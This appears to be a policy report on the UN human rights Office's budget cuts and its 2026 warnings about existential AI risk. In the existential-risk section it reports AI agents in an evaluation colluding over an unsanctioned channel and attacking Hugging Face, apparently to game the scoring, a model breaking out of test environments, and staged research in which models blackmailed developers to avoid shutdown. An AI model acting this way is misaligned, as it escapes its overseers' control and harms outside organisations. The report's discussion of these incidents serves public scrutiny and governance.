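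The Office lost about 300 of its 2,000 staff and reduced its presence in 17 countries, according to UN News' *‘Human rights cannot wait’*. The General Assembly also abolished 117 of the Office's posts for 2026. ISHR's *States endorse slashing of human rights budget* explains that nearly all of them were already vacant because of a hiring freeze during the cash crisis.

The United States is responsible for much of the shortfall. It gave the Office $36 million in voluntary funding in 2024 and then stopped. Human Rights Watch's *The UN funding crisis and human rights work* (2026) reports that the United States has also withheld billions of dollars in obligatory dues from the UN as a whole, and that China has paid late. ISHR's *How States try to defund human rights at the UN* accuses China and Russia of using UN budget committees to cut human rights funding in particular.

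The UN human rights system got some relief in mid-2026. On 30 June the General Assembly changed a rule that would have forced the UN to refund contributions it had never received. *Türk's term as UN human rights chief extended despite US warnings* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that on 24 July the Assembly reappointed Türk for four years by 144 votes to 10, with 13 abstentions, despite opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel. But voting for the High Commissioner does not require a government to contribute money. In November, the treaty bodies were still warning that states had failed to deal with the funding crisis, according to ISHR's *Treaty bodies sound the alarm* (2026).

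### What the cuts meant for AI work

It is hard to say how much the Office spends on AI. In an information note to the Human Rights Council, Al-Nashif (2025), then Deputy High Commissioner, wrote that the UN Secretariat had no system for reporting money by individual mandate. The UN publishes cost estimates for new Council resolutions, but these don't show what the Office actually spent. The figures for the whole Office cannot be used to estimate its AI budget.

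In a letter of 16 June 2025, OHCHR (2025) listed 18 activities it could not deliver, or could deliver only in part, in 2025 or 2026. None was a report on AI, and the Office published its study of states' duties on AI a year later. Three concerned digital technology: a report and five workshops on children's safety online, a report on cyberbullying of older people, and a report on internet access. The Office had also postponed a report on data, discrimination and privacy from 2024 to September 2025.

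The cuts affected the staff who work on technology. Al-Nashif named digital technology as one of six areas where the Office could do only part of the work the Council had requested to expand the Office's capacity. By July 2025 the Office had received 73% of its approved regular budget, but salaries and other fixed costs took most of that, leaving only 35% of the planned money for activities. A moderate budget cut can therefore stop most workshops, travel and outside expertise, even if the staff who write reports keep their jobs. The Working Group on Business and Human Rights, whose members are unpaid, lost at least a third of its sessions and one of its two annual country visits.

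Limited funding is a particular problem for the Office's digital advisory service, which helps governments with laws and policies on technology. The Office's 2026 report ends by recommending the service to states, but the service can grow only if resources are available. Al-Nashif also said that the Office had scaled back training and expert advice on legislation in individual countries. Governments that lack the skills to assess AI systems most need this help, and they may have to wait for it.

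### Is the work cheap for its effect?

Türk replies that human rights work is "low-cost, high-impact" and takes up a very small share of UN spending. He is clearly right about the cost. Al-Nashif estimated that the 17 thematic activities on the June 2025 list would have cost about $2.3 million in total, or roughly $135,000 each. That average covers subjects from HIV to drinking water and is not an estimate for AI, but it suggests that a modest sum would pay for many reports and meetings.

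The impact is harder to establish, particularly for AI. Most of Türk's examples come from field work, such as helping to free nearly 5,000 people from arbitrary detention in 2025. He also said that the Office had influenced nearly 140 legal and policy reforms that year, but acknowledged that people ask whether the Office was the cause. According to Sweden's ambassador, an outside assessment of the Office as a whole by MOPAN, a network of governments that evaluates international organisations, found strong performance in many areas despite limited resources. None of this shows that the Office's advice on AI is as effective as its field work.

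In December 2025, during a year of heavy cuts, the Office launched HRDx, a service that brings human rights data together in one place. The project responds to the Office's own complaint that UN documents are scattered.

Member states are responsible for most of the shortage, but the Office decides how to divide the money it receives. Al-Nashif wrote that it treated all the Council's mandates as equally important, whatever their subject. Sweden, one of its supporters, has encouraged it to prioritize more. If the Office thinks AI is as urgent as Türk says, it could protect that work from cuts, but it would then have to tell some Council members that it was cutting work on their mandates instead.

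## The 2026 warning of existential risk and the responses to it

### From bias to extinction

Türk's public warnings about AI became much more severe during 2026. In a July 2025 speech, published by ReliefWeb, he had listed risks to privacy, jobs, equality and access to information. That November he told a UN forum that AI could become a "modern-day Frankenstein's monster", SpaceDaily reported, but the threats he named were still to privacy, political participation, free expression and work. When UN News asked him in February 2026 about the biggest human rights risks from AI, he named inequity, bias and discrimination. He also worried that developers might build something "you don't control anymore", but his example was hate speech against the Rohingya on social media in Myanmar rather than an AI system escaping human control.

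On 7 September 2026, Türk opened the 63rd session of the Human Rights Council with a speech that the UN published as *HRC63* (2026). He said he shared the fears of "industry insiders" that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". In his view, AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, is too powerful. He asked the countries that host AI companies, and those in the supply chain, to agree at a minimum on red lines, which are limits on what AI may do or be used for regardless of the benefit. He also wanted independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry.

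According to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*, a spokeswoman for the Office pointed to that summer's Hugging Face incident. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity evaluation communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026), the evaluator METR found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

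Anthropic had also disclosed in July that its model Claude had broken out of test environments and into the systems of three organisations, Gizmodo noted. The mention of blackmail probably refers to research that Anthropic published in 2025, in which it put 16 models into invented situations. Türk did not mention that the break-ins were real while the blackmail was staged.

These incidents show that developers can temporarily lose control of their agents, which is far less serious than extinction. Türk did not explain how AI might cause an existential catastrophe or how likely he thought one was. The spokeswoman described failures that could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. Such failures could be terrible, but humanity would recover from most of them.

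### The open letter

A week later, on 14 September, Türk published an open letter on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports its main requests:

- Countries that host frontier AI companies should require them to report serious incidents.
- Those countries should verify what the companies' AI systems can do.
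- They should make human rights due diligence mandatory.
- The United States and China should align their approaches, so that competition does not cause a "race to the bottom".

The Office usually asks for mandatory due diligence. Incident reporting and capability checks are more common in AI safety policy, and they would let a government act on a danger before anyone knew whose rights it threatened. Türk also urged states to work through multilateral institutions, since no country can govern the technology alone.

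The letter warned of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives", and Türk listed threats to the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security. This stretches the term "existential", because a threat to privacy can be very serious without endangering humanity's survival or long-term prospects. The broad usage links Türk's older concerns to his new one, but makes it harder to tell which of his measures he thinks would prevent a catastrophe.

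### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harm?

Many researchers who study how AI affects people's rights distrust such warnings. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. They argued that hypothetical dangers drew attention away from harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power in a few hands.

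The critics also suspect companies' motives. Daily Sabah reported in 2023 that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google refused to join that pause, but that senior figures at Microsoft and Google then endorsed a short statement on the risk of extinction, which proposed no specific remedies and so committed them to nothing. When AI executives issued new warnings in September 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026) suggested that they had political goals before the US midterm elections, stock market listings to consider, and an interest in setting the terms of their own safety rules.

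There is some evidence against the claim about attention. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about existential risk from AI worried more about catastrophe, but no less about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. These results are reassuring about public opinion, but they are weaker evidence about officials, whose time is limited. Someone in the Office who spends a month on loss of control can't spend that time on welfare algorithms.

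A warning can benefit a company and still be true, and some of the people giving this one have little to sell. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's new scientific panel on AI, told UN News (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development, even though slower development could cost many of them money.

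So far, the objection applies poorly to Türk himself. In the September speech he put the existential warning between a complaint about the "handful of men" who control AI and a passage on jobs, democracy and the environment. He does not seem to have dropped any of the Office's earlier demands, and his letter asked governments to bind the companies whose fears he shared.

### Can human rights law deal with a catastrophe?

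Other critics think the Office is right to worry but is using the wrong tool. Hin-Yan Liu, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, argued in *AI Challenges and the Inadequacy of Human Rights Protections* (2021) that the familiar human rights problems with AI are the easiest, because the human rights system already recognises them as problems. Liu wanted to end what he saw as its monopoly on dealing with harm.

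Human rights remedies depend on identifiable victims, but extinction would leave no one to bring a claim and no court to hear it. If a developer loses control of a system, several companies and governments may share the blame. No human rights treaty sets the level of capability at which a developer has to stop development.

The best reply is that states have a duty to protect life before anyone dies. In its General Comment 36 (2018), the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that this duty extends to reasonably foreseeable threats, and that a state may violate the right to life even if nobody is killed. The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar duty in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). Methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul in 1993 and killed 39 people, two years after experts warned the authorities of the danger. The court found that Turkey had violated the right to life, but it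 ruled 11 years after the explosion, and the danger of methane was already well known before the explosion.

Courts have also started to adapt to harm that affects a whole population. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), the same court held that Switzerland had done too little about climate change. It refused to treat four individual women as victims but let their association bring the case. A group worried about frontier AI could try something similar, but its case would be weaker on the facts, since the judges in the Swiss case could rely on decades of climate science and agreed temperature goals.

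The precautionary principle helps with this kind of uncertainty. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the principle forbid everything, because regulation carries risks too. For example, a pause in AI development might delay a new medicine. The milder Rio wording avoids this objection, but regulators still need some idea of the probabilities to work out which measures are cost-effective.

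Türk replies that safety means more than survival and includes actively protecting people, communities, institutions and future generations. In March 2026 The Elders, a group of former leaders, published a declaration that also argued for a broader idea of AI safety, and opposed self-regulation. The names on it include Bengio and Mary Robinson, a former High Commissioner.

This is a good argument about goals. If humanity survived under a permanent dictatorship that used AI to crush all opposition, that would be an existential catastrophe even in the strict sense, largely because people would have lost their rights. But an engineer can't use this argument to decide which test result should stop a training run. The critics are right that human rights law lacks such thresholds, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the law is irrelevant until disaster strikes.

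### What both sides want, and open models

People who start from catastrophe and people who start from rights often ask for the same measures.

| Measure | Use against catastrophe | Use in protecting rights |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing before release | Can reveal dangerous skills, such as helping to make a biological weapon | Can reveal discrimination or leaks of private data |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Warns other developers and governments when agents escape | Gives people who suffered harm evidence for a claim |
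| Red lines | Could prohibit the uncontrolled release of agents that attack infrastructure | Could prohibit social scoring and mass surveillance |

The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* asked for binding requirements on companies covering disclosure of risks before deployment, independent audits and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Most AI safety researchers would welcome these requirements.

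The Global Call for AI Red Lines also combined the two sets of concerns. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported that more than 200 prominent figures, including 10 Nobel laureates and scientists at leading AI companies, released it in September 2025. They wanted governments to have red lines in place by the end of 2026. Their examples, some of which CoinGeek reproduced, include social scoring, mass surveillance and the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. Türk took up the idea of red lines in his speech but did not say what they should prohibit.

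The two sides would still disagree about open models, which anyone can download and run. Suppose a developer wants to release one that excels at biology. Someone concerned mainly with catastrophe would stop the release if tests suggested that the model could help make a dangerous virus, because users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Someone who starts from rights would first ask whether a narrower restriction would work, such as supervised access for hospitals and universities. They would also weigh the harm that blocking the release would do to free expression, research and poorer countries. The Estonian diplomat Rein Tammsaar told UN News that developing countries fear an "AI divide" that leaves them behind, and a ban on open models would leave even more power with the few companies Türk complains about.

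Suppose some experts put the chance of the release leading to an epidemic that kills 10 million people at 1 in 10,000. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, and many risk analysts would oppose the release on that basis. Other experts put the chance at 1 in a million, which reduces the expected toll to 10. A proportionality test doesn't show which estimate to use, or exactly how to weigh 1,000 expected deaths against millions of people's access to a useful tool. Risk analysts have a rule for weighing them, but the result depends on the probability of an epidemic, which nobody knows well.

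The Office's demand for continuous due diligence may favour caution here, since a developer cannot monitor or correct copies that it no longer controls.

### The companies agree, but do not reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, two days before Türk's letter. Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026) described it as a call for AI firms to slow down. According to Global Issues, Amodei argued that companies should keep making progress but take the time they need to build safeguards against AI agents going rogue. He proposed third-party evaluation of models, more coordination between companies and cooperation between governments. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed.

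Türk welcomed the essay but wrote that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient". He wanted governments to require companies to act responsibly and to hold them accountable if they did not.

No frontier AI company appears to have replied publicly to Türk's letter. On 23 September, AI developers instead urged the Security Council to set international safety standards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. They warned that AI could escape human control, help people develop biological weapons and concentrate power in too few hands, risks similar to those Türk had listed. Unlike the Office, the Security Council can adopt binding resolutions, although the United States and China can each veto them.

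By 1 December, OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for legal limits on superintelligent AI, as Euronews' *OpenAI ve Anthropic* (2026) reported. That brought them closer to Türk's position on regulation, but there is no sign that his letter was the reason.

### Washington and Beijing

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) describe it as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Each company promised to set up "robust internal controls", work with an independent external auditor, and form a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", a remark that Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) also reported in *Trump,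 top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

An external auditor is a step towards the independent verification Türk wanted. But an audit that goes no further than a company's own board is much weaker than one that reaches a regulator, and companies face no fines for breaking moral obligations. The signatories acknowledged that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Amodei said at the meeting that how to address the risks was still under discussion.

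Trump has shown little interest in going further. On 14 September, the day of Türk's letter, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, "Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...", September 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, "Trump warns against robust regulations...", November 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States opposed any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

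China's government is more supportive of global governance, at least in its official statements. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. The government emphasises sovereignty and equal access to the technology more than the individual rights the Office defends, so it could support common safety standards and still reject most of what Türk means by safety.

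Türk is also badly placed to bring the two governments together. In his September speech he criticised China over Xinjiang and Tibet, and the United States over deaths in immigration custody. That is his job, and dropping the criticism so that they would listen to him on AI would damage the Office more than it helped. A narrow agreement on the worst dangers, negotiated outside the Office, may be more realistic. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

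### The Council and the new UN bodies

The Human Rights Council's 63rd session ran from 7 September to 7 October. Türk had addressed his AI proposals to companies and the countries that host them, rather than asking the Council for a particular resolution. States could respond in the general debate, which produces statements rather than decisions. *63rd session of the Human Rights Council* (United Nations, 2026) lists speakers in that debate from Russia, Hungary, Nigeria and many other countries. The Council had not produced the red lines Türk wanted, and six weeks after the session closed he said there were still "no common rules to pace or steer AI development".

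In the speech, Türk also welcomed two newer UN bodies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss common approaches, first met in Geneva in July 2026. In a speech there, published by the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres put safety first among his priorities and wanted countries to align how they test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI supplies the evidence. Its members include Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, whose main worry is lies that spread faster than facts, so both sides of the dispute are represented. Neither body can impose rules, and the Dialogue will not meet again until May 2027, in New York, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

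Türk returned to the subject in Geneva on 19 November, the same day as Trump's remarks on regulation. He said that five technology companies owned more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, and that a "select few" governed the technology in an "almost mediaeval way", with virtually no checks or accountability (Kitson, 2026, *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way*). "When people discuss the chances of civilisational collapse", he said, they should ask "who decides what chances we take?" That question is probably his most useful contribution to the debate on catastrophic risk, because it is fair whichever experts are right about the odds.

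He also compared AI with a bottle of milk, which must go through layers of testing and rules before it reaches a shop. The comparison is a good argument against letting companies approve their own products. But food inspectors know which bacteria to look for and how many are too many, and nobody has yet agreed on equivalent standards for frontier models.
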